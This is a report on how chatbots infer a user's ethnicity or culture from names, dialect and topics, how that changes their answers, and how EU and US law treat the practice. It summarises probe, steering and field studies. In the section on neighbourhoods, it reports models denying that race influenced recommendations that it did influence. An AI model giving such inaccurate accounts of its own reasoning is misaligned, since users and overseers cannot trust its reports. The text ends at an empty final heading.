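# Legal and ethical limits on AI systems that infer a user's ethnicity or culture and change their answers

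## Guessing a user's background: how it happens and what the law calls it

A chatbot can guess a user's ethnic or cultural background from how they write, and the guess can change the answer. The user may never have mentioned their background, and usually cannot tell that someone else would have got a different reply. The law has no single name for this. In Europe, data protection law covers what companies do with information about people, equality law covers how they treat people, and the EU AI Act adds rules for AI systems. In the United States, most of the relevant rules are in civil rights statutes.

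An inferred attribute is something a system has guessed about a person from other information and that the person has not stated. Implicit personalization means changing an answer because of an inferred attribute when the user has not asked for the change. Explicit personalization means changing an answer because of something the user has stated or set.

### How text gives a background away

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, is a statistical model of text. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board's pool of outside experts, describes how developers build one. They collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings, like "king" and "queen", get similar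 lists. The model then predicts the next token in a passage, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce it. This repeats thousands or millions of times, and further training turns the result into a usable assistant. The finished model answers a user one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it.

That text includes the user's name if they gave one, their spelling, the dishes and cities that came up, and how they talk about relatives. These details are correlated in the training text. For example, pages that contain the name Ngozi mention Lagos and jollof rice much more often than pages that contain the name Siobhán. A model therefore learns the associations without anyone programming it to look for ethnicity, and they can influence the next token unless something counteracts them.

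The simplest illustration has nothing to do with ethnicity. What color is a football? Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, point out that the spelling "color" suggests an American, whose football is brown, while someone who asks about its "colour" probably has a black and white ball in mind. A model that ignored the spelling would have to mention both balls. They turn the example into a definition. A question has a meaning and comes from a person with some background B. The model can produce its answer Y from the meaning alone, or from the meaning and a guess at B. Implicit personalization takes place if, with the meaning held fixed, there are two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ for which

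P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)).

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the user's background instead of observing it. The formula compares probability distributions because a model can answer the same question differently on two tries, so one pair of differing answers proves little. In 2024, Jin and colleagues thought researchers could not find the model's guess about the user's background inside the model and switch it directly. They switched it indirectly by rewriting the question in the other group's style while keeping its meaning, then compared the answers over many pairs.

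The cues can be very ordinary. For *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers generated matched conversations that differ only in small hints, one per user message, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference. No message names the group. A hint of this kind is a proxy: a feature such as a name, dialect or postcode that stands in for ethnicity because it correlates with it. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), seemingly harmless data can reveal sensitive characteristics once a system combines enough of it. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU.)

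Proxies can also lead to wrong guesses. In the tests for *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models inferred users' preferences correctly 48.9% of the time when the preferences fitted a common stereotype, and 33.0% of the time when they went against it. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when models had to distinguish the user's preferences from other people's, so a user who mentions jollof rice because her flatmate cooks it is hard to judge correctly. The tests covered preferences, not ethnicity, and the models are a year old, but guessing ethnicity from food and hobbies has the same weakness. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments that found racial stereotypes in models' answers once the models had inferred a user's race.

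### Ngozi's three requests

Ngozi, an invented user, has her first name in her chatbot profile. She writes "I'm coming" to mean she'll be right back, as people in Nigeria and Ghana often do, and she mentions making jollof rice on Sunday. She has not said where she or her family comes from. In one evening, she asks for a dinner idea, advice on taking a job abroad against her parents' wishes, and suggestions for neighbourhoods and credit cards that would suit her.

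A chatbot that takes Ngozi for Nigerian might suggest egusi soup, a Nigerian dish made with ground melon seeds, instead of the pasta bake it would suggest to another user. This changes the content of the answer, and a wrong guess does her little harm. If she asks about a job, the chatbot might give more weight to family duty than it would for a user called Emma. This changes the values behind the advice, and Ngozi cannot see what Emma was told. If she asks about neighbourhoods or credit cards, it might list areas where many Nigerians live and leave out others, or put a card with a worse interest rate at the top. This changes her opportunities, since she is unlikely to apply for a card she has never heard of.

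Jin and colleagues' case studies vary in much the same way. They class adapting to British or American English as good for the user, and adapting to a user's economic background in education as bad. Answers that suit someone who believes misinformation please that person but harm society. It would therefore be odd to approve or condemn implicit personalization as a whole, because much depends on what the user asked for.

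In this report, Ngozi lives in Dublin when the discussion concerns European law and in Chicago when it concerns American law. Her location also affects what a system can guess about her background from her spelling. If she writes "colour" in Chicago, she probably learned to write somewhere else, but in Dublin that is the usual spelling.

### Four routes to an adjusted answer

The egusi soup can reach Ngozi in different ways. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), researchers separate personalization that infers a background from a query, personalization that uses explicit information, and work that predicts behaviour from a user's history. For legal purposes this needs some adjusting, because a history can hold things the user said and things the system guessed, and because a device setting is a weaker sort of statement than a sentence about oneself. That gives four routes:

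1. The user states a background. Ngozi writes that she is Nigerian and would like to cook something from home.
2. The user or the device sets a language or region. Her phone is set to English (Ireland), so the chatbot gives prices in euros and suggests ingredients that Irish shops sell.
3. The model picks up cues within one conversation. It takes in the name, the idiom and the jollof rice, and the answer shifts. No label remains afterwards.
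4. The system stores an inferred label and reuses it. A note that Ngozi is Nigerian stays with her account, and later answers draw on it.

Stating a background and choosing a setting are both explicit personalization, though the setting is the less clear case. Ngozi may never have chosen hers, because phones come with a region already filled in. English (Ireland) also reveals almost nothing about her ethnicity, since her neighbours have the same setting, whereas a phone set to Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria, would reveal a lot.

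The difference between a passing cue and a stored label roughly matches the Council of Europe's distinction between a model and the system around it. A model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to provide the memory. In a typical design, a program writes a short note after a conversation, saves it with the account, and places it before the user's next message, where the model processes it like any other text. Companies already store facts about users in roughly this way. With such a note, Ngozi could ask for a dinner idea a month later, give no cue, and still get egusi soup. She could also find and delete the note if the company lets her see it, which she couldn't do with a guess that lasted only while the model was writing.

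In practice the two can blend. A system might save only what Ngozi said, such as that she made jollof rice on Sunday, and leave the model to infer her background again each time. Experiments on personalization do not always test such inferences. *Tailored to you* (2026) gave a model participants' questionnaire answers and summaries of their earlier conversations, but instructed it not to speculate further about the participants. The paper calls the effects of a model adjusting to its own inferences an important gap. Findings that people like a personalized chatbot may therefore have little to do with the chatbot making guesses about them.

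### What "Nigerian background" can mean

The phrase "a Nigerian background" combines several things that the law treats separately. The two most relevant European texts are the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) and the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Race Equality Directive, which requires member states to ban discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. The table compares their lists of protected characteristics with those in the main US civil rights statutes.

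| Term | What it means | What a system might guess about Ngozi | In the two EU texts | In the main US statutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | A social classification, mostly by appearance and ancestry | Black | Listed as "racial origin" | Listed |
| Ethnic origin | Descent from a group with shared history and customs | Igbo, from her first name | Listed | No separate entry; can fall under race or national origin |
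| National origin | The country a person or her ancestors came from | Nigeria | Not listed | Listed |
| Nationality | The state whose citizen a person is | Hard to say: Nigerian, Irish or American | Not listed; the directive expressly leaves it out | Generally not listed |
| Culture | Habits, tastes and values, which people can take up or drop | Cooks West African food, defers to parents | Not listed | Not listed |
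| Language | What a person speaks or writes | English, perhaps Igbo | Not listed | Not listed |
| Locale | A device setting for language and region | English (Ireland) or English (US) | Not listed | Not listed |

EU lawmakers were uneasy about the term "racial origin" in the first row, so both texts state that using it does not imply acceptance of theories about separate human races.

The categories in these rows overlap. The directive does not define ethnic origin, but according to the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, the EU's Court of Justice describes ethnicity in terms of groups that share a nationality, religious faith, language, culture and traditions. Language and culture are therefore not protected by themselves, but they help to define ethnicity, which is protected. The directive also leaves out nationality, but in the *Feryn* case the Court found direct discrimination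 where an employer had announced that he could not employ "immigrants", a word that names no ethnic group. The GDPR includes "cultural" identity among the things that can identify a person, but omits culture from its list of sensitive data.

### The legal terms

The GDPR applies to personal data, which the EU defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This definition has been under review. The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would amend the GDPR, but *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, October 2026) reports that the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position.

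The GDPR protects special category data more strictly than other personal data. They include data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

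Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Its examples include predicting a person's preferences, interests, behaviour or economic situation. Ethnic origin is not listed, but the examples follow the words "in particular", so the list is not exhaustive.

The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data are processed. It can be a company, a public authority or an individual. Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, so for a chatbot it matters whether the developer, the business offering it to customers, or both made those decisions.

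The Council of the European Union defined two forms of discrimination for equality law. One of these, direct discrimination, occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. The comparison can be with a real person or a hypothetical one.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule or practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

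In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race. The claim depends on the reason for the treatment, so the person who sues normally has to prove intent.

Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. The person suing does not have to prove intent to discriminate, but not every civil rights statute allows disparate impact claims.

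## Laboratory tests: how names, dialect and topics change a chatbot's answers

Most of these legal rules depend on whether a chatbot has inferred Ngozi's background and whether that inference changed its answers. Researchers investigate this by taking real or invented conversations, changing only a name, a dialect or a topic, and comparing the answers. They need to test for the inference and the change separately, because a model can infer a user's background without changing its answers, and wording can change an answer even when the model has inferred nothing about the user.

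### What a model can infer from messages

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues asked language models to infer personal details such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' posts. In *Beyond Memorization*, they reported that a model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time. But Reddit posts are public conversations with other people, and requests to a chatbot might reveal less.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated for research. An openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, first removed messages in which users described themselves, for example as a mother or an Indian. It then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country of residence from the remaining messages.

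They scored the guesses using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (how many of the guesses for a group are right) with recall (how many members of the group the model finds). Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When Llama settled on the right country, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages.

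Llama made far more errors with some groups than others. It correctly identified 95% of the Indian users and 75% of the Nigerian ones, but only 53% of the Pakistani ones, and often mistook those it missed for Americans or Britons. It also mistook almost half of the women for men, and put nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found that it treated technical skill, and fluent English without local slang or currency, as signs of living in the West. Brazilians were easier to identify because they wrote in Portuguese. A model's explanations do not reliably show how it reached its answers, but these are consistent with the pattern of errors.

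Zaman and Garimella did not test ethnic origin, which is different from country of residence. They collected caste data but left it out of the experiment because they feared legitimizing automated caste profiling. For 212 of the Indian users, they did test religion, which, like ethnic origin, is special category data under the GDPR. The model scored 0.71 using these users' ChatGPT histories and 0.83 using their YouTube searches.

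A single conversation reveals much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 participants from 75 countries. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large and recent model, to guess seven attributes of the person in each conversation. For ethnicity it scored 0.68, while always naming the most common group would have scored 0.73. Kimi did better than that strategy only for gender and English proficiency.

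These results are compatible. Months of messages contain many more clues than one chat, and country is probably easier to guess than ethnicity because languages, currencies and institutions point to it. The comparison suggests that a chatbot with access to Ngozi's whole history can guess her background much more reliably than one that has only this evening's dinner request.

### Why a strong cue can be wrong half the time

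Even a cue that is closely tied to a group can produce many wrong guesses if the group is small. Suppose that 6% of a chatbot's users belong to an ethnic group, and that 80% of them mention a certain dish, compared with 5% of other users. About half of the users who mention the dish would be outside the group, even though members are 16 times as likely to mention it.

Now take 10,000 users. The group has 600 members, of whom 480 mention the dish. Of the 9,400 other users, 470 mention it too. A system that labels everyone who mentions the dish therefore labels 950 people, and 470 of those labels, or 49.5%, are wrong. In symbols:

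P(member | cue) = (0.80 × 0.06) / (0.80 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94) = 0.048 / 0.095 ≈ 0.505.

The system also misses 120 members who never mention the dish. Its overall accuracy is still 94.1%, because it correctly leaves 8,930 people unlabelled. A system that labelled nobody would be right 94.0% of the time, so a high accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score for always giving the most common answer.

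Mislabelling is more common for smaller groups. If only 1% of users belonged to the group, the same cue would be wrong for 86% of the people labelled. A second cue of equal strength would raise the share of correct labels from 50.5% to about 94% if the two cues were independent, but often they aren't. Someone who learned to cook jollof rice from a Nigerian flatmate may also have picked up "I'm coming" from her.

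### Names

Chatbots often have a user's name. It was the most common note OpenAI found when it examined what ChatGPT had stored about its users, according to Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) in *Presumed Cultural Identity*. They used 900 popular first names from 30 countries to test what models do with a name. They tested GPT-4o mini and four models that anyone can download: Aya, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral-Nemo.

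Each model received an instruction containing a name and then a question about food, clothing or traditions that mentioned no culture. Another model judged whether the suggestions leaned towards the culture associated with the name. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 91% of the time. Some answers lean towards a culture even without a name, so Pawar and colleagues subtracted that share:

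effect of the name = share of leaning answers with the name − share without it.

On average, names raised the share of leaning answers from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Most names had little effect, but for names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States the effect was between 20 and 35 percentage points. The judge disagreed with people on about one answer in eleven, so its errors could explain smaller differences but probably not ones this large.

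When several countries shared a name, answers tended to lean towards one of them. For Juan, they leaned 13.9% towards Mexico and 3.0% towards Peru, which is of little use to a Peruvian user with that name. Pawar and colleagues also asked models to list the countries a name might come from and then pick one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada but picked another country. The experiment treats each country as a single culture, so it could not show whether a model associates Ngozi with Igbo cooking in particular or just with Nigerian cooking.

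### Universities and neighbourhoods

Ngozi also asked about neighbourhoods. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested such requests on seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024). They generated about 120,000 requests for American universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race. Others implied it through dialect or something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation the user volunteered for. The rest gave no indication of race.

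They then looked up who lives or studies in the places each model recommended. If a model recommended five neighbourhoods to a Black user, the score was the average share of Black residents in those five. Stating a race changed the score a lot for everyone except White users. Mentioning things associated with a race changed it less, but consistently. Dialect had a minimal effect.

After each answer, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model whether the user's race had influenced the answer. The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, grouped by the model's reply. The first column is for requests that gave no sign of race.

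| Model | No sign of race | Model did not acknowledge an influence | Model acknowledged an influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1 | 15.1 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The models acknowledged the largest shifts. But even when they didn't acknowledge a shift, the recommended neighbourhoods had more Black residents than those in the first column. When users had only implied their race, models acknowledged its influence at most 7.7% of the time. A model's reply to such a question is newly generated text, and the model keeps no log of its reasons, so Ngozi can't find out what happened by asking the chatbot.

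White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the default answers already suited White users best. Users who hide their race therefore avoid the stereotypes but still don't get a neutral list.

Chatbots can also stereotype users who state their ethnicity, although these users at least know what they told the chatbot. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended only a small set of neighbourhoods, which together held 7.8% of the three cities' Black population. Gemini's recommendations covered more than half of that population. The models also gave different reasons to different groups, citing science and engineering programmes to students who said they were Asian and agricultural programmes to students who said they were Black.

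### Dialect

In the best-known experiment on dialect, published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had models make decisions about hypothetical people. According to the summary in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, features of African American English alone led to harsher criminal sentences and less prestigious jobs. Many Black Americans, though not all, speak this dialect, which has its own grammar.

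Hofmann also co-wrote a newer study, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), in which models advised users instead of judging them. A user might ask whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The correct answer did not depend on race. To signal that a user was Black, the researchers used a typical name, an earlier conversation by a Black participant, an explicit statement, or a translation into African American English. "I have had unexplained weight loss", for example, became "I done had unexplained weight loss". They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

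Dialect still changed the answers, but the direction varied. The experiment covered three models and three kinds of advice, giving nine comparisons between Black and White users. In six of them, dialect shifted the advice in the opposite direction from most of the other cues. The experiment therefore doesn't show that newer models consistently give worse advice to people who write in African American English. It also doesn't show that the harsh sentences have gone away, because it didn't test sentencing.

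Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the race of the user behind each prompt. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.3% of the users who said they were Black, but only 9.7% of those who wrote in the dialect. OLMo never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its answers to dialect and standard English differed more than those of the other two models. Implicit personalization, by definition, requires an inferred attribute, and OLMo may have responded only to the grammar. A person who writes in the dialect gets different advice either way, but a law that regulates guesses about people would have less to apply to if the model was responding only to grammar.

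Some evidence suggests that a model's guesses about race matter too. In an analysis of GPT-5.2's salary advice, the model's guess was associated with a difference of about $1,239. The race the cue was meant to signal had no statistically significant effect once the analysis controlled for the guess.

### Reading the guess inside a model

A model's statements about a user may differ from what it has inferred about them. In 2024, Jin and colleagues doubted that researchers could access the model's internal guess. Other researchers have since come close to doing so for models whose internals are publicly available.

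As a model processes text, each of its layers updates the list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are known as activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the user from this list. For each group c, it computes a score

s(c) = w(c) · h + b(c),

where h is the list of activations, w(c) is a list of weights and b(c) is a constant. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results added up. The group with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on conversations for which they know the right answer.

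Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user gave an introduction and then made six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some introductions included the user's age, gender, race or social class, and others included none of these. Some requests mentioned items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users, and others mentioned neutral items, such as bread. The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions, not on the requests.

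When users had not stated a race but mentioned stereotypically Asian things, the probe classed the user as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figure rose from zero with neutral topics to 24.6% with stereotyped ones. When the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. But when one user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

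Telling a model who you are helps, but it sometimes follows the stereotype instead. When users had introduced themselves to Gemma as white and then mentioned things associated with another group, the probe picked that other group more often than the stated one. Gemma's visible answers changed most clearly for gender. Depending on the pair of genders, stereotyped topics made it mention the wrong gender in an extra 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers to questions where gender was relevant. The visible change was weaker for race, where Gemma became less likely to repeat the user's stated race when asked for it. There is therefore good evidence from one small model that answers follow a stereotype over an explicit statement of gender, but the evidence for ethnicity is weaker.

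### Changing the guess

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether it matters, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In one common method, known as steering, they add the probe's weights for a chosen group to the activations:

h′ = h + N · w(c).

The number N sets the strength. The model then continues from h′ as if the text itself had produced it.

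Yida Chen and colleagues turned this into a tool for users in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Their dashboard showed people the model's guesses about them and let them change those guesses. The idea is appealing because it would let Ngozi inspect and correct what the model assumes about her. But Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that a language model wrote the training conversations to suit particular kinds of users, largely by relying on stereotypes. A probe trained on those conversations may partly be detecting stereotyped topics.

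Neplenbroek and colleagues used the same method with their own probes to correct wrong guesses. After they steered a model towards the user's stated identity, that identity was the model's most likely description of the user in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. If N was too large, the model answered with only the group's name.

Stopping the model from guessing was much harder. When users had said nothing about themselves, the researchers steered the model towards the probes' "no information" class, but its answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A control of this kind might let Ngozi correct a wrong label but not remove it, and people who would rather not tell a chatbot their ethnicity need to be able to remove it.

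*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* tested five models on matched conversations with and without small cultural hints, using 50 pairs for each group. Each model was asked to recommend five films. Hints associated with Black users changed the recommendations of all five models. Hints associated with White users did not change any model's recommendations, which is similar to what Kantharuban and colleagues found for neighbourhoods.

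For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activations of the neutral conversation from those of the one with hints. The larger the difference, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. They then averaged the differences for a kind of hint to get a direction v, scaled to length 1, and reduced the activations along it:

h′ = h − α · (v · h) · v.

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of h that lies along v. Larger values overshoot: at α = 5, the remaining component along v points the opposite way and is four times as large as the original.

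Removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B at α = 5 reduced the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also hinted at age, and by 9.2 points in those that also hinted at gender. Removing a random direction of the same size made almost no difference. On this model, the method moved answers up to 9.2 times as far as telling the model to ignore demographics. On Mistral-7B, that instruction sometimes made things worse. The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 points. These results are encouraging, but the comparison with the instruction used α = 5, which pushes the model away from a group and doesn't just make it neutral.

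The researchers often could not remove one attribute without affecting others. They tried 18 combinations of models and attributes. The targeted content fell significantly in seven, and the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those. On Mistral, they could remove gender without affecting race. On Qwen, removing race also removed much of the adaptation to age, which could harm a child for whom the model had been choosing suitable films.

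It is also unclear what the direction represents. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, and the model recommends films about Black families, it may have inferred her race or may only be continuing with the topic. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

### What prompt-based tests cannot show

The measured effect of a user's ethnicity depends on which cue researchers use to signal it, such as a name or dialect. Tonneau and colleagues compared how a chatbot's answers shifted when they added different cues to a prompt. The shifts for Black and White users were nearly identical when both groups were signalled in the same way (a correlation of about 0.98), but less similar when the same group was signalled in different ways (about 0.66). A study that used only one kind of cue would have got the direction of the racial difference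 wrong in about a third of cases. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six cues across seven models and likewise warn that the choice of cue can change a study's conclusions about bias. A result based on names may therefore not carry over to dialect or to ethnicity in general.

Staged conversations also contain more hints than people normally give. Six requests in a row about stereotyped foods and hobbies can show whether a model can respond to such hints, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens. Neplenbroek and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by adding a question about salary, benefits, health, law or politics to the end of conversations written by real participants. They tested three models and compared the answers across ethnic groups, regions, ages and other categories.

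Most of the differences between groups were tiny. Where salary advice differed significantly, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On yes-or-no questions, at most two answers in 50 changed. However, recommended salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

Gemma's salary recommendations varied more with the topic of the earlier conversation than with the user's group. Among users who had discussed the same topic, recommendations differed by an average of $1,483 within the same group and $1,508 between groups. Among users who had discussed different topics, the figures were $1,677 and $1,681. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it. None of these topics should affect the salary someone asks an employer for.

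However, groups differ in the topics they discuss. Younger participants talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. A group can lose out in this way even if the model never guesses who belongs to it. Accounting for topic reduced the influence of group membership by only about 15%. Telling the models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user helped only with political questions.

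Even these tests don't closely match normal use. The participants were paid to chat, and the researchers added questions that the participants had not asked. The models had to answer with "yes", "no" or a number, so the tests could not detect changes in tone, detail or emphasis. Emphasis matters most in cases like Ngozi's question about her parents, which researchers have mainly studied by asking models to answer with the values of a given country. Tonneau and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's developer interface. The ChatGPT app has its own instructions and filters, so its answers can differ. Field studies are needed to find out whether staged cues exaggerate the differences that real users of ChatGPT and Gemini encounter.

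## ChatGPT and Gemini in real use: what users want and what they get

In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared what people want from a personalized chatbot with what their own accounts give them. In April and May 2025, they surveyed 1,200 people in the United States about a set of 60 possible requests. They also had 800 people put the same 13 questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and send back the answers. In both studies, half of the participants were Black and half were White, with equal numbers of men and women.

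### What people want personalized

Each person in the survey saw 20 of the 60 requests and ticked the ones they would want a personalized answer to. The researchers defined personalization as "automatic customization" based on what a chatbot already knows or has inferred about the user. This is broader than implicit personalization because it includes facts the user has stated before. For example, someone who once mentioned a nut allergy and wants dinner ideas without nuts would tick the box.

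The table gives the results for nine of the requests, some of them shortened.

| Request | Wanted a personalized answer |
| --- | --- |
| What should I make for dinner tonight? | 66% |
| What should I say about my strengths and weaknesses in a job interview? | 63% |
| What qualities should I look for in a long-term partner? | 56% |
| What are some good college majors for me? | 52% |
| What are some low-risk investments? | 48% |
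| What's a haircut I should get? | 47% |
| What should I do if my landlord won't return my deposit? | 36% |
| How do I apply for a green card? | 23% |
| Can you write Python code that calculates a factorial? | 21% |

People wanted personalization more often for subjective requests (48%) than for objective ones (34%), but they disagreed about every request. Their general views were also hard to reconcile with their choices. When asked to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% told it not to personalize anything related to work, yet help with a job interview ranked second among the requests people wanted personalized.

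Far fewer people wanted a chatbot to take their race into account. Support peaked at 36% among Black respondents, for a poem about identity and belonging, and at 27% among White respondents, for a haircut.

Black respondents chose race for more requests than White respondents did. They also worried more about both stereotyped and generic answers, a combination that Wang and colleagues call a double bind. Overall, respondents worried slightly more about generic answers than stereotyped ones, but only the question about generic answers had an introduction. In it, the researchers told people that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated, and Asian or White, and that default answers might be aimed at those users.

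Preferences also shifted with the chatbot's appearance. Some respondents saw a chatbot with the face of a White woman called Kate, some saw one with the face of a Black woman called Imani, and some saw no face. Respondents wanted personalization for 43.5% of requests when they saw Kate and 40.6% when they saw Imani. Black respondents wanted more race-based personalization from Kate, and White respondents wanted more from Imani. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may read the face as a sign of who the company built the chatbot for.

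Most of the topics for the 60 requests came from OpenAI's analysis of real ChatGPT use, but the researchers had ChatGPT turn them into questions that might call for personalization by gender or race. The requests are therefore not a neutral sample of what people ask, and the survey may overstate average demand.

### What the accounts recommended

In the field study, participants turned on personalization, opened a new chat for each question and copied the answers into a form. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that ChatGPT users had GPT-4o mini and Gemini users had Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine of the questions each asked for five recommendations: haircuts, films, cuisines, dating apps, companies, restaurants, college majors, credit cards and neighbourhoods in California.

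To measure how much the answers varied between users, the researchers took the five most common recommendations for each question and calculated

score = 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5,

where r₁ is the share of users who received the most common recommendation, r₂ the share who received the second, and so on. If everyone gets the same five films, the score is 0. If each of the top five films reaches only a fifth of users, it is 0.8.

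Seven of the questions matched requests in the survey. For most of these, Wang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots personalized more than people wanted. The comparison is rough, because the survey figure is a share of people and the score is a share of recommendations. Answers also vary by chance, but chance can't explain all of the variation. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked the models the question about companies outside any account, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers, compared with 35% in real accounts.

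For cuisines, by contrast, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one. At these rates, Ngozi would be far more likely to get another pasta bake than egusi soup, even though people most wanted personalized answers about dinner.

Dating app recommendations also varied less than people wanted, and suggestions for specialised apps often went to the wrong users. ChatGPT recommended BLK, an app for Black singles, to only 6 of 189 Black users. It recommended Grindr, an app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men. GPT-4o mini never suggested such apps when the researchers queried it outside an account, so something in the accounts must have prompted these suggestions, but it didn't reliably reflect users' identities.

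### Did Black and White users get different answers?

The researchers counted how often each item appeared in the answers to two groups, such as Black and White users. They turned the counts into shares, p₁, p₂ and so on for one group and q₁, q₂ and so on for the other, and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance:

D = √(½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2.

D is 0 if both groups get the same mix of items and reaches its maximum if they have no items in common. Because any two groups will differ a little by chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. They had registered 22 comparisons in advance and adjusted the results for the number of tests.

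Most of the racial differences were not statistically significant. The clearest differences were by gender. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. Women tended to get cards with lower annual fees and neighbourhoods with lower household incomes. The gaps were small, and a card with a low fee may be the better deal, but US law bans discrimination in housing and credit.

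Gender may be easier to guess than race, as Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found with single conversations. The chatbots didn't follow users' wishes about race either. A quarter of survey respondents wanted their race considered when they asked for haircut suggestions, but the suggestions for Black and White users differed little.

These results don't establish that the chatbots treated both groups equally. The test had 200 Black and 200 White users per chatbot, so it could have missed small differences. It also compared lists of items, not the explanations that came with them. The researchers kept those explanations private because many mentioned personal details to justify a recommendation. Age could also have hidden or created differences, because 49 of the 200 Black ChatGPT users were under 25, compared with 9 of the 200 White ones.

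The study also covered only Black and White Americans, so we can't infer from it what happens to Asian or Hispanic Americans, or to an Irish user with a Nigerian name. Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 319 had the free plan, at a time when personalization relied on a short list of saved facts rather than whole conversation histories.

### Staged prompts compared with real accounts

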